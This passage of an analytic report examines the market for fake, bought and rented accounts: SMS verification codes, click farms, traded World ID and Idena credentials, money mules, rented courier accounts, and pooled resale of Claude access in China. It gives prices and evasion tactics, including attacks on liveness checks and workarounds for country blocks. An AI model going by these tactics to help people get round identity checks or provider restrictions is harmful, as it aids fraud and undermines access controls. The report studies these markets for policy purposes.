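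Unlike the other platforms, WhatsApp and Telegram let other users see an account's phone number, including its country code. This may explain why code prices for these two platforms rose before elections. The team looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Codes for numbers in the country holding the election rose in price by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They suspect that people running influence campaigns were buying local numbers. The price rises are consistent with this, but they don't show who the buyers were, and ordinary fraudsters might also exploit elections. At the worldwide average prices, the increases come to only 11 cents for Telegram and 15 cents for WhatsApp, which suggests that sellers could meet most of the extra demand.

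### Likes, views and comments

Click farms sell views, likes and comments to make a post or video look popular. They use large numbers of accounts, which workers operate by hand or with software. In 2022 and 2023, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to a report by a NATO research centre in Riga that COTSI cites.

These prices limit what a farm can pay its workers. If a worker tapping by hand takes five seconds per like, they would produce 720 an hour, which sell for 72 cents. The farm's profit and the cost of phones and accounts come out of that, but the remainder could still be comparable to the 15 to 30 US cents an hour that CAPTCHA workers earned in 2010. A worker could easily bring in the same 72 cents by writing one comment about every four minutes. For views, the farm would need 6,480 an hour. If each view takes 30 seconds, that means 54 phones playing videos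 without a break. People could plausibly be producing the likes and comments by hand, but views at this price must come from software or from racks of phones with very few people looking after them.

An account on one of Meta's platforms has to deliver more than 70 likes to recover the cost of its phone code alone, which averages 8 cents. If a platform regularly closed such accounts after 50 likes, the business would be unprofitable at these prices, even with no change to the sign-up check. Such low prices suggest that most accounts last well beyond that point.

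Comments used to be expensive because people had to write them, but AI has probably made them cheaper since 2022. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Roozenbeek says such accounts can now adapt their messages to the people they talk to, which makes them more persuasive and harder to spot.

There is better evidence of how much the farms that sell codes produce. Police say the Ahmedabad group sold around 21,000 codes in four to five years, at roughly 100 rupees each. That is a little over a dozen codes a day and total revenue of 2.1 million rupees, or about 420,000 to 525,000 rupees a year. If all the codes came from the 4,500 SIM cards police linked to the group, each card produced fewer than five on average. The group dealt mainly in WhatsApp accounts and evidently did not spread the cost of its cards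 over hundreds of platforms.

A hundred rupees is roughly a dollar, close to the index's average for WhatsApp. The Mumbai group allegedly charged far more, about $13 in cryptocurrency for each WhatsApp code. Police seized 669 SIM cards and 100 handsets, most of them basic keypad phones. The group's customers were fraudsters in Cambodia who wanted Indian numbers to approach Indian victims, and they could easily afford it. One victim transferred 2.23 million rupees, more than the Ahmedabad group is said to have earned from all its codes.

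Sellers of accounts and codes have repeatedly changed their methods to avoid detection. The Twitter merchants registered accounts at random times of day and from network addresses all over the world. Sellers of Google accounts opened fewer than 20 from any one address. The Ahmedabad group moved its sales from Telegram to WhatsApp groups. The Cambridge team supports labels that show which country an account came from, but when X introduced them, many of the sellers in the team's study were already offering ways around such labels.

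### Whether higher prices last

Google's changes to its phone check returned the price of an account to its old level, and the merchants had only partly adapted by April. Governments have tried something similar by making phone numbers harder to get.

Russia's law had the most visible effect. It banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers. Sellers based in Russia still offer numbers from other countries. Russian codes had cost 8 cents on average and British ones 10 cents, so the ban added 2 cents per account for a buyer who could use either. It matters more to someone who needs a Russian number, for instance to run a Telegram account that looks local. Russia has since tightened its SIM card rules too. From 6 August 2026, SIM card sellers who repeatedly break the rules on recording which device a foreign customer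 will use face up to a year in prison, as the Moscow news agency Агентство «Москва» reported in *Закон об уголовной ответственности за нарушения при оформлении SIM-карт иностранцам вступил в силу* (2026).

Britain has targeted the equipment by banning SIM farms. The Crime and Policing Act received final approval on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and its ban on SIM farms took effect about six months later. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025) explains that possessing or supplying a SIM farm becomes an offence unless the person has a good reason or has made adequate checks. The penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and a fine of up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. As the ban took effect, police and the phone company VodafoneThree announced eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million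 stolen card details, according to Baldock's *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (2026).

Arrests don't show that prices have changed, and a month is too short to judge the ban. The Cambridge team proposes using its index to measure the ban's effect. The ban may not cover sellers of virtual numbers, because the Home Office defines a SIM farm as a device that holds SIM cards, and these sellers don't need one. The government can extend the ban to other technologies later.

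The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, fined Tismi, a company that supplies phone numbers, £437,500 for failing to stop scammers from misusing them, as Jackson reported in *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse of UK phone numbers* (2026). It has also told networks to limit the volume of messages from pay-as-you-go cards, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. The limit should make it harder to send mass scam texts, but it will do little about fake accounts, because a farm that sells codes only has to receive messages.

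Singapore police arrested 20 people and investigated 42 more in an August 2026 sweep, on suspicion of registering SIM cards for illicit purposes, according to AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026). The risk of arrest gives people a reason to charge more to register a card in their name, provided they know about the risk and the police keep enforcing the law.

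The Japanese and Australian prices are the best evidence that codes can stay expensive, since they are averages over a whole year. If the British ban raised the price of a code from 10 cents to the Australian $3.24, someone who wanted a single account would pay about three dollars more, but verifying 20,000 accounts with British numbers would cost $64,800 instead of $2,000. A click farm that earns a tenth of a cent per like would go out of business unless it could use American numbers at 26 cents.

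## One credential per person: World ID and Idena

One worker can solve CAPTCHAs all day, and one SIM card can receive codes for hundreds of platforms. A check that tests uniqueness lets each person pass only once, so a buyer who wants 1,000 accounts has to find 1,000 people. World, formerly Worldcoin, tries to enforce this limit by scanning people's irises and issuing each person a credential called a World ID. Idena, a much smaller network, has all its members solve puzzles at the same time. Both projects rewarded people for joining, and recruiters soon began paying others to join for them.

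### A limited supply of people

Uniqueness matters most when a provider closes accounts. If the provider uses a simpler check, the same hired person can often open a replacement. A uniqueness test lets the provider refuse that person permanently, so the buyer has to hire somebody new. Suppose a network runs 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic reported, and each lasts 30 days on average. It needs about 667 new accounts a day, or 243,000 different people a year. If accounts last only three days, it needs 2.4 million people a year.

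Recruiters would start with people who live near a scanner and accept the least money. They would run short of these people long before they ran out of people altogether, and would then have to travel further or pay more. The price per account should therefore rise with the number a buyer wants, though someone who needs only one would still pay the lowest price.

Privacy protections weaken the one-per-person limit. WorldDAO's *World ID*, a copy of the project's 2023 white paper, explains that each person has a separate code, or nullifier, for each application. An application can recognise a returning user but can't match its users with those of another application, so a person banned from one website can still verify on another.

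### The trade in World IDs

To get a World ID, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and irises. The Orb checks that a live human is present, and the system compares the irises with those of everyone already enrolled. In spring 2023 World was promising free cryptocurrency tokens to anyone who enrolled, but people in mainland China could not sign up. On 18 May the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that some of them were buying verifications from Cambodian villages and Africa.

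The lowest price BlockBeats reported was $30 according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), but $20 according to CoinDesk's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China* (2023). CoinDesk also found listings on the shopping site Taobao for as much as 499 yuan, or about $71. BlockBeats's original post, which ForkLog reproduces, valued the sign-up reward at $20. Anyone who paid $30 was presumably betting that the tokens would be worth more after launch.

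Some headlines described a trade in iris scans. World replied that sellers were handing over verified World IDs, not the scans themselves, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*. If so, the Orb had correctly verified that each ID came from a real person who had not enrolled before, but the ID then ended up in a stranger's app.

The most detailed account of the trade comes from a reseller called Allen. Jessy, a reporter for the Chinese outlet Golden Finance, interviewed him after he returned from Kenya. Allen ran the business for about three months alongside a full-time job. His local staff took hired workers to the Orbs. He paid workers $1 each at first, and $3 once other teams were competing for them. His total cost per account rose from $6–7 to $9–12, mainly because he had to tip the staff at the Orbs, who would have noticed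 the groups he kept sending. He sold the accounts for $40 each.

The worker whose irises were scanned received between 2.5% and 7.5% of the sale price. Tripling the workers' pay added only $2 to the cost of a $40 account, so a shortage of willing people would have to raise wages a great deal before buyers noticed.

Allen says he sent about 100 people a day to each location at the peak, while a genuine user turned up roughly once an hour. Each of his five teams could produce 80 to 100 accounts at a location. If each team visited one location a day, they would produce 400 to 500 accounts, not far short of the 667 a day that the 20,000-account network would need. He guesses that a dozen Chinese teams together produced thousands a day.

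World told reporters in May that it knew of "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups. World's account and Allen's may both be right, because Allen says at one point in the interview that the busiest days were in early June, after World's statement, though at another point he says they were in May. His figures for his own business are more reliable than his guess about his rivals, but nobody has checked either.

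### What World did about it

In May 2023, World replaced the fixed QR codes in its sign-up procedure with changing ones. According to Allen, World's regional managers in Kenya then noticed that some locations were enrolling far more people than others, and cracked down. Police also arrested one of his employees, who paid nearly 250 yuan, about $35, to be released. The most profitable period lasted only two weeks. Allen attributes the end of the business partly to unrest in Kenya and partly to the token's launch, which gave the token a public price and left less room for a markup.

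The white paper describes stronger measures. With face authentication, the user's phone compares a new selfie with the picture the Orb took. Iris authentication requires another visit to an Orb. WorldDAO's *Operations*, from the same copy of the white paper, also describes a reset that lets people return to an Orb to get a new ID and deactivate the old one. World can also revoke IDs that came from a compromised Orb or a fraudulent operator.

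The trade continued for at least another year. *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, in The Straits Times, draws on visits to a Singapore shopping mall on six days in May and June 2024. Most of the people queueing for the Orb were migrant workers following an agent's instructions. One said that workers received about $45 on average for handing over their accounts (about US$33 if these were Singapore dollars). In August the Singapore Police Force (2024) announced five arrests on suspicion of providing payment services without a licence. Three of the five had allegedly recruited people to open accounts, then paid them cash to take over the accounts and tokens.

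World began a trial of face authentication on 19 September 2024 (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). In July 2025 it paused scanning in Germany because organised groups were paying refugees and homeless people in Berlin to enrol, according to DL News. The groups wanted the tokens people earned by enrolling, and a face check at a later log-in would do little to stop them. The Berlin case therefore doesn't show whether face authentication makes it harder to use somebody else's ID.

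The prices don't show whether World's countermeasures had an effect either. The workers in Singapore earned at least ten times as much as those in Kenya, but wages are much higher in Singapore, and by 2024 the tokens had a market value. Either fact could explain the difference on its own.

The protection also varies with the website. Each one decides whether to ask for a new face or iris check. Biometric Update reports that the version of World ID announced in April 2026 has three levels of assurance, from lowest to highest: a selfie, an official identity document, and proof of being a unique human. A website that accepts selfies loses much of the Orb's benefit.

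### Idena's human pools

Idena went further than World by making everyone retake its test every one to three weeks. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger that its members' computers maintain, and it launched in August 2019. At a set time, all members have two minutes to solve six puzzles by choosing the arrangement of pictures that tells a story. Because everyone does this at once, very few people can pass on two accounts, and almost nobody can pass on three. Members who keep missing sessions eventually lose their verified status. Bots failed to pass between 2019 and 2022.

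Idena also had a defence against account sales. It paid members in tokens and locked 20% of their earnings in the account as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key, the secret code that controls it, could withdraw the stake, but this cancelled the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's money, withdraw the stake and leave the buyer with an unverified account.

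Operators got round this by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. The operator typically held the key from the start and paid someone to attend each session. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) calls this practice "puppeteering". In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to take part. Idena put warnings on the puzzle pages, but the pools kept growing.

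In March 2021 Idena decided to allow pools openly. Members could assign their accounts to an operator, who collected the rewards, and each pool got one vote however many accounts it had. Idena hoped that this would bring hidden pools into view and let people join one without giving up their keys. It also made pools cheaper to run. Previously every account needed its own node, a continuously running copy of Idena's software, but now one node could serve a whole pool. If r is the reward per account, t the cost of a person's time, n the cost of a node and a the number of accounts, an operator's profit changed as follows:

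before: a × (r − t − n)

after: a × (r − t) − n

Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%, while the share of independent accounts fell from 62% to 27%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and found signs in every one that the operator had the members' keys. They looked for accounts that joined or left a pool at the same time or one right after another, which suggests that one operator was using many people's keys. They also traced the tokens and found that in most pools the operator kept all the rewards, and new members' accounts sent over even what they had earned before joining.

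Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools had only 23 operators. In May 2022 these 23 controlled about 40% of Idena's accounts and 48% of its rewards, and the three largest controlled 19% of the accounts. One Indonesian pool grew to more than 1,400 accounts within a year. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part.

The ledger can't show whether members understood the arrangement, and some may have given an operator their key for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues think most probably did not, because they found no advertising for such a service and no customer complaints. That absence is weak evidence, but the Russian and Indonesian operators, who controlled about 14% of the network, said openly that they paid people to attend.

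### What the people in the pools earned

An account earned a median of $14 per session between January 2020 and May 2022, and as little as $1.60 when the token was cheap. This money went to the operator. Ohlhaver and colleagues do not know what the operators paid their workers, so they use local incomes of $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia as a guide. If a session takes half an hour, as they assume in one place, a worker paid at those rates would get 36 cents in Indonesia or $1.09 in Russia, and the operator would keep most of the $14.

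On these assumptions, renting a person for a session every one to three weeks costs between 2 and 16 cents per account per day, before the operator's other expenses. A World ID bought for $30 that works for a year costs about 8 cents a day. Idena's repeated sessions changed how people supplied accounts, but they probably did not make an account much more expensive to keep.

### How the pools collapsed

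The independent members could still respond, because each pool had only one vote. In May 2022 they held 27% of the accounts but 89% of the votes, and they changed how Idena paid rewards. An account's rewards now depended partly on how many tokens it had staked, though they rose less than proportionally with the stake. Pool operators had been selling their tokens as soon as they could, so their accounts had little staked.

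A network of five pools, which had peaked at 1,280 accounts in June 2022, disappeared after the change. The Indonesian pool closed after further changes to the rules, and its operator withdrew the stakes and sent the tokens to an exchange. The timing suggests the new rules hurt the pools, but the token's price had also been falling, and a low enough price would have made them unprofitable anyway. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so both have an interest in the new system's success, although they openly acknowledge that the old one failed.

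The remedy also moved Idena away from its original aim of rewarding every person equally, because people with more money in the system now received more.

### Personhood credentials

In August 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials that would give the holder a different pseudonym on each website, much as World ID's nullifiers do. The credentials would expire and require repeated authentication, which should work well against a thief, who does not have the owner's face. Idena required a similar check at least every three weeks, but operators still gained control of at least 40% of the accounts with the owners' cooperation.

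Their preference for several issuers creates another difficulty. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers, each person has five to offer and can sell four without losing access. The supply is still finite, but up to five times larger. A website could accept only one issuer, but that would exclude people who don't trust that issuer or can't reach it.

Ohlhaver and colleagues have a more basic objection to such systems, which is that proving 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 bodies doesn't show that 1,000 people are making the decisions. They would replace a single global credential with many overlapping forms of identity, rooted in the groups people belong to. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, would combine personhood credentials with evidence that a person is reputable. A good reputation takes time to build, so its owner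 has something to lose by lending it. But newcomers and people with few connections online may find it harder to get access.

The American military's Institute for National Strategic Studies objects that an iris-based system binds people to it permanently, which limits cancellation and revocation. This permanence makes bans effective, but it also means a website could shut out a Kenyan labourer for life over something a stranger did with an ID that earned the labourer $3.

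### What would make a credential expensive to rent

Repeated checks would cost a buyer more if they came without warning. Idena announced its sessions in advance, so an operator paid for only half an hour at a time. For unannounced checks, the operator would have to keep people on call, and under a uniqueness rule each person can cover only one account per website. A full day's pay would be $5.74 in Indonesia or $17.41 in Russia, based on the median incomes in *Compressed to 0*. People who could answer their phones while doing other work would accept less, but probably more than a few cents. Honest users would only have to look at their own phones, although some would be driving or asleep when the request came. The check would also have to be hard to fake, and WorldDAO concedes that a website can't fully trust the software or camera on a user's phone. It recommends face authentication only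 for lower-stakes uses.

A credential also becomes more expensive to buy if its owner needs it for other things, and World is adding such uses. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists partnerships with Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World ID for Zoom became available to businesses in October. Someone who signs contracts and joins work calls with a World ID would want far more than $30 for it. Allen's workers had no use for one, and they insisted on banknotes because they did not want to be paid in cryptocurrency. They would have had little use for it later at home either, since Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Kenya among the countries that have banned World or taken action against it. Recruiters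 can look for people in that position. Some people may sell or lend even a useful credential, as some lend out their bank accounts for money.

A credential is worth less to buyers if sellers can reclaim it. If half of all sellers reclaimed a $30 World ID immediately after selling it, buyers would pay an average of $60 for each one that lasted. Sellers who waited a few months would instead shorten the average account lifetime, which would hurt someone stockpiling accounts but not someone who needed access for a day.

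Few sellers may return to the Orb, though. Some of Idena's operators complained that members had stolen tokens the operators considered theirs, and in one case the ledger suggests that a member had obtained the keys and emptied the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe such cases as rare, even though those members had tokens to gain. A worker who sold a World ID for $3 gains little from another trip to the Orb, except the chance to sell a new ID.

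WorldDAO warns that resetting a World ID can change a person's nullifiers, so a website may mistake a returning person for a new one. If a website offers each person one free trial, a seller could supply another after every reset. World could limit how often people reset their IDs, but the limit would also apply to people who had lost their phones or had their IDs stolen.

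## Bank and gig-work accounts opened by one person and used by another

The law has required banks to check customers' identities for decades, so banks know better than most companies what happens when a genuine customer passes the check and then lets somebody else use the account. Delivery and ride-hailing companies have the same problem with workers, and several now repeat face checks during the working day.

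### The parts of a check

A remote identity check usually starts with the document. The company looks for signs of forgery and reads the expiry date. A genuine document shows that a person with that name and photograph exists, but a thief could submit it too, so the company compares the photograph with a selfie of the applicant. Because the thief might hold up a picture of the owner, the company adds a liveness check.

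The selfie match and the liveness check catch different kinds of fraud. According to the news site IT-Online, 47% of the biometric checks that the identity company Smile ID rejected in southern Africa involved a selfie that did not match the claimed identity, and 40% involved an attempt to fool the liveness check.

Many companies also run a duplicate search to check that each person has only one account. The search compares the applicant's face, document or device with those of existing and former customers, so it can also find people the company has banned. DoorDash (2024), an American delivery company, says it stops an average of 4,600 attempts a week by couriers it had removed for breaking its verification rules. But a company normally searches only its own records, so a person can still lend out one account at each of ten companies.

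Everything described so far happens at sign-up. Only later monitoring can reveal a change of user, by looking for changes such as a new phone, an odd log-in or an unusual payment. Smile ID, which sells such monitoring, reports in *From ‘Selfies to Signals’* (2026) that in data from over 200 million checks in 2025, fraud attempts at log-in and similar points outnumbered those at sign-up by more than five to one. Many of these attempts are probably by thieves breaking into strangers' accounts, so the ratio doesn't measure how many owners lend theirs.

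### Money mules

A money mule lets criminals move stolen money through the mule's own bank account. The mule is often a genuine customer who opened the account honestly, perhaps years earlier, so there was no fraud to detect at sign-up.

The best British figures come from Cifas, a not-for-profit service whose members record suspected fraud in a shared database. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 cases in 2025 under a new category for money mules. The 20,000-account network that Anthropic reported would need about that many stand-ins to pass identity checks.

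Members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). If the annual figure for 2025 counts the same thing, there were about 7,700 cases in the first half of that year and more than 14,000 in the second, so the latest half-year total was no higher than the one before it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the year-on-year rise to better detection and to the new category.

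The database also contains only the cases that members notice and report. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*, which describes an analysis by the British security think tank RUSI, reports that filings fell by 17% in the first half of 2025 despite a surge in mule accounts. There are presumably more mules than the database records, but these figures don't show how many more.

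Mules tend to be young. In the first half of 2026, 57% of cases involved people under 30 and 17% involved people under 21. Recruiters attract them with fake jobs and "business opportunities", or by overpaying for items the mules are selling online. Some lend their accounts willingly, while others may not understand what they have agreed to until the bank closes the account.

A mule account doesn't have to last long to be useful. RUSI found that over half of the money entering mule accounts leaves within an hour. Closing accounts sooner would make it harder to use the same mule for many victims, but it would hardly affect a criminal with one large payment to move. Closing AI accounts sooner would likewise hardly affect a buyer who needs the model for a single task.

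### Faking a person and hiring one

Figures on rejected selfies cover only failed attempts to get past identity checks, though they are sometimes read as showing how people succeed. The largest recent set comes from Persona (2026), which also runs Anthropic's check. The company analysed just over 27 million selfies from early 2026 that its software had rejected as fraudulent.

Persona divides attacks on liveness checks into presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a mask, picture or recording, and injection attacks, in which someone replaces the camera's video with another video.

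| | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

Presentation attacks made up 86.2% of the total, and 76.5% of all rejected selfies contained no AI-generated content. Even among injection attacks, videos of real people were nearly three times as common as AI-generated or altered ones.

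Persona sells the checks, so it has an interest in showing how much fraud they stop, although its main finding, that most attacks are crude, does not obviously help it sell them. The bigger problem is how it counts fraud. It records each attempt separately, and some groups use bots to make hundreds of thousands of attempts, so 27 million selfies could come from far fewer people. Persona also treats every selfie that failed for a fraud-related reason as fraudulent, though its customers set different thresholds and one might accept a selfie that another rejects. The total does not include every failed selfie from the half-year.

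Willing stand-ins do not appear in these figures. Suppose 1,000 people try to open accounts for others, 900 of them with pictures of strangers and 100 with their own faces and passports. A perfect check would reject the 900 and approve the 100. The company would report 900 frauds, all of them fakes, and count the 100 stand-ins among its honest customers. If the number of stand-ins doubled, the number of rejected selfies would stay the same.

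Some cases fall between faking a person and hiring one. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says that many of the injected videos show people who were tricked into sharing a selfie, or who took money without fully understanding what it was for. In early 2025 Persona passed on reports of packages containing personal details, documents and a video selfie for $12. A recording like this is cheap partly because the seller can resell it, whereas a stand-in has to be available for each new check. But a live stand-in should pass a liveness check that a recording might fail.

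### Renting a courier's account

Gig platforms such as Uber and DoorDash check a worker's identity, and often their driving or criminal record, before letting them work. A person who can't pass may rent an account from someone who has. Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* reports on a survey by TransUnion, which sells identity checks. One in four gig workers, and nearly one in three younger ones, said they had rented or sold access to an account. Even if the true share is half that, account lending is too common for platforms to blame on a few criminals.

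In early 2025 the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, found 80 Facebook groups, with more than 800,000 members in total, that dealt in driver and courier accounts. Its report *For Sale on Facebook* quotes one seller asking $115 for 30 days' use of a DoorDash, Uber or Uber Eats account, and another asking $185 a month for an Uber account. The researchers did not contact the sellers or test whether the accounts existed.

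The first seller also offered to sell the same types of account outright for $350 to $430, or 91 to 112 days' rent. Buying would therefore make sense only for someone who expected the account to last at least three or four months. A renter also has some protection that a buyer may lack, because an owner who wants next month's rent has a reason to keep the account working.

British prices are somewhat higher. In mid-2025, riders were renting out their accounts for as little as £40 a week, according to a Sun report cited in BBC News' *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers*. One man offered an undercover reporter an account for £70 a week and was already lending out eight others, according to AOL's *Why your takeaway delivery rider could be an illegal Channel migrant*. The Sun claimed that some asylum seekers earned up to £1,000 a week on the apps. A £70 rent would take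 nearly a quarter of a £300 weekly income, but the person paying it may have no other way to earn money.

In *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’*, Sigona and Piemontese, migration researchers at the University of Birmingham, describe one such renter. Ibrahim, a Sudanese man, came to Britain on a care worker's visa. When the government revoked his sponsor's licence, he had 60 days to find a new employer. He could not find one, so he began delivering food on another person's account. He has since applied for asylum and may not work while he waits for a decision. Sigona and Piemontese describe account renting as built into a system that treats riders as self-employed.

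British delivery riders may send a substitute to work in their place, so account renting is hard to distinguish from permitted substitution. Interviews from 2021 and 2022 in The Conversation's *I’m always delivering food while hungry* show that some account holders, usually couriers themselves, used the rule to rent out several accounts at once. Others lend an account to a friend for free. Checking for payments would miss these loans, and the price of renting an account matters little to someone who can borrow one from a friend or relative.

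### Verified accounts for training AI

AI companies depend on a similar workforce, which data-labelling companies pay to write prompts and grade answers used to train models. Pay depends on the worker's country, so a verified American or European account is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to such accounts, both real and fake. After the reporters alerted Meta, it removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

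Two reporters tested the market for these accounts in several ways for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Posing as a Spanish resident, they found a man who wanted to open an account in that person's name at Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI. They stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he obtained ten working accounts a day, but nobody has checked this claim.

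The reporters then agreed to buy an account for $70. The seller took the money, demanded and received another $30, and then asked for $50 more. The reporters gave up, having paid $100 without getting an account. This is only one purchase, but it shows why advertised prices can be much lower than what buyers end up paying. If half of all sellers behaved like this one, a buyer would lose an average of $100 before finding an honest seller, bringing the average cost of a $70 account to $170.

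In a third test, the reporters posed as an account owner who would give a worker 40% of the earnings. Several Kenyans replied, and one said a Canadian owner already gave him 50%. The seller who took the $100 had claimed his account paid $35 an hour. At that rate, an owner who keeps 50% to 60% takes $17.50 to $21 an hour, or $140 to $168 over an eight-hour day, which is around 40 times the daily rent on the DoorDash account. Owners can demand this much because the work pays far better than the same work on a Kenyan account, and probably also because the platform pays the owner first.

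Outlier does find some of these accounts. One organiser complained that it had blocked 40 of his and that he could not work out why. He did not know what to change, which suggests that a platform gains from keeping its methods secret. The company told AlgorithmWatch that it uses behavioural signals as well as identity checks, but did not say directly whether it can be certain who does the work. Scale AI's customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, so this uncertainty affects the companies that now check their own users.

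### Selfies during the working day

In 2023, DoorDash began asking its couriers for a new selfie every month, according to an Associated Press report carried by AccessWDUN (2024). Software compares the selfie with the face on the courier's identity document. Biometric Update's *Persona’s selfie biometrics power more real-time ID verification for Dashers* identifies the software as Persona's. By December 2024, more than 150,000 couriers were taking these checks each week. DoorDash had also begun asking some couriers for a selfie immediately after a delivery, to make the checks harder to predict, and was using a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious accounts.

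DoorDash's monthly closures of inauthentic accounts more than doubled in a year, and by July it had closed more than in all of 2023. The checks clearly found accounts that the company had been missing. They may also have reduced sharing, but a rise in closures can't show this, because closures would also rise if more people were sharing accounts. DoorDash would not estimate how many of its couriers were sharing accounts.

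The British government pressed for similar checks. After a meeting with ministers on 30 June 2025, Deliveroo and Uber Eats agreed to more frequent and more sophisticated face checks, and Just Eat agreed to check daily instead of monthly, according to the announcement *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. The companies had already acted against thousands of accounts. ComplyCube, which sells such checks, says in *Changes In Right to Work Digital Identity Checks for Gig Platforms* that by May 2026 the Home Office had more confidence that the registered people were doing the work. It does not follow from this how many accounts people still share.

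How much a check raises the price depends on what the owner must do to pass it. An owner who rents out an account for £40 a week and takes one selfie a day earns £5.71 per selfie, which is generous pay for a minute's work. Daily checks should therefore raise the rent only a little if the owner is free to answer them. They hinder outright sales more, because the buyer needs the original owner every day. The Financial Times found someone on Facebook offering to help people who were "struggling with renting an Uber Eats account due to selfie verification", so the checks were causing trouble for renters, and others saw a chance to charge for help.

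Some platforms also check who controls an account, whereas an AI company would need to check who is using it. Deliveroo's *How do I complete the identity check?* tells riders that they must take the video selfie themselves, even when a substitute is using the account, to prove that they still control it. This works against someone who has stolen the account, but the owner can pass the check while another person does all the work.

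Frequent checks can harm honest workers. Uber Eats has settled a driver's claim that its facial recognition was discriminatory, according to the trade magazine Personnel Today, and riders told Sigona and Piemontese that platforms suspended them without explanation or a way to appeal. A courier whose account is closed by mistake loses their income. An AI subscriber would usually lose less, but a programmer who depends on a model for work would be almost as badly off as the courier.

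### What banks have and AI companies lack

Delivery platforms collect commissions and AI companies collect subscriptions no matter who uses the account. Without a legal duty, both have some reason to overlook account lending that causes them no trouble. Banks have such a duty, and Britain has been moving gig platforms closer to one. Shufti's *Gig Economy*, a vendor's page, says that a 2025 law extends fines of £60,000 per illegal worker to these platforms.

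The new duty was due to take effect on 1 October 2026. *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a valid check will not protect a company if it should have been reasonably apparent that the person at work was someone else. The firm advises companies to check identity again when a worker changes assignment and to approve substitutes before they start. Two months is too short to see whether the duty has reduced account renting. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to check identity and how hard to look for a change of user afterwards.

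Banks can also warn one another through Cifas, which has nearly 800 members in banking, retail, insurance and telecoms. A mule caught by one bank may therefore have trouble opening accounts elsewhere, which is a serious loss for anyone who needs a bank account. A building worker who passes a face check for someone else's Claude account loses only access to Claude if he is caught, and he may never have wanted it. If AI companies shared a list of stand-ins, they could all refuse him, but he might not care about that either. An honest user listed by mistake by one company would also lose access to all the others.

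Criminal law can raise the price of borrowing an account even when few lenders are convicted. A lender who thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance of a punishment they would pay $50,000 to avoid should want an extra $50. In Britain, money mules can face up to 14 years in prison, according to Which?'s *Young people fuelling bank account fraud as money mules* (2017). In 2021, American prosecutors charged 19 Brazilian nationals over rented and sold driver accounts that they had opened with stolen identities, and 11 had gone to prison by April 2025. A courier who lends an account in their own name is more likely to risk losing the account than going to prison, and the same is probably true of most people who lend an AI account.

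People still become money mules despite the threat of prison. Someone who believes they have found a job does not charge an extra $50 for the risk, which may be one reason recruiters look for young people and advertise the work as legitimate. If people abroad were hired to pass an American AI company's identity checks, prosecuting them would be harder still.

Banks also have the advantage that the stolen money may still be in the account when they discover the fraud. They can freeze what is left and follow the rest to the next account. So much leaves within an hour that they have to act quickly, which is why RUSI wants them to share more data in real time. An AI company that discovers a rented account can block further requests, but it can't recover the answers it has already given. To prevent harm from those answers, it has to recognise a dangerous request before the model responds, whoever's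 name is on the account.

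## Resold access to Claude in China

Chinese resellers of Claude pool hundreds or thousands of accounts and sell the use of them by the token, the small piece of text by which AI companies bill software developers. Customers share the pooled accounts, whereas a courier who rents an account normally has it to themselves. The resellers' customers often pay about a tenth of Anthropic's official price per token, so people Anthropic tries to exclude can pay less than the customers it accepts.

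### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic does not list China as a supported country and blocks connections from there. To open an account, a user also needs a foreign phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, Qian wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. A code from a foreign number costs only cents.

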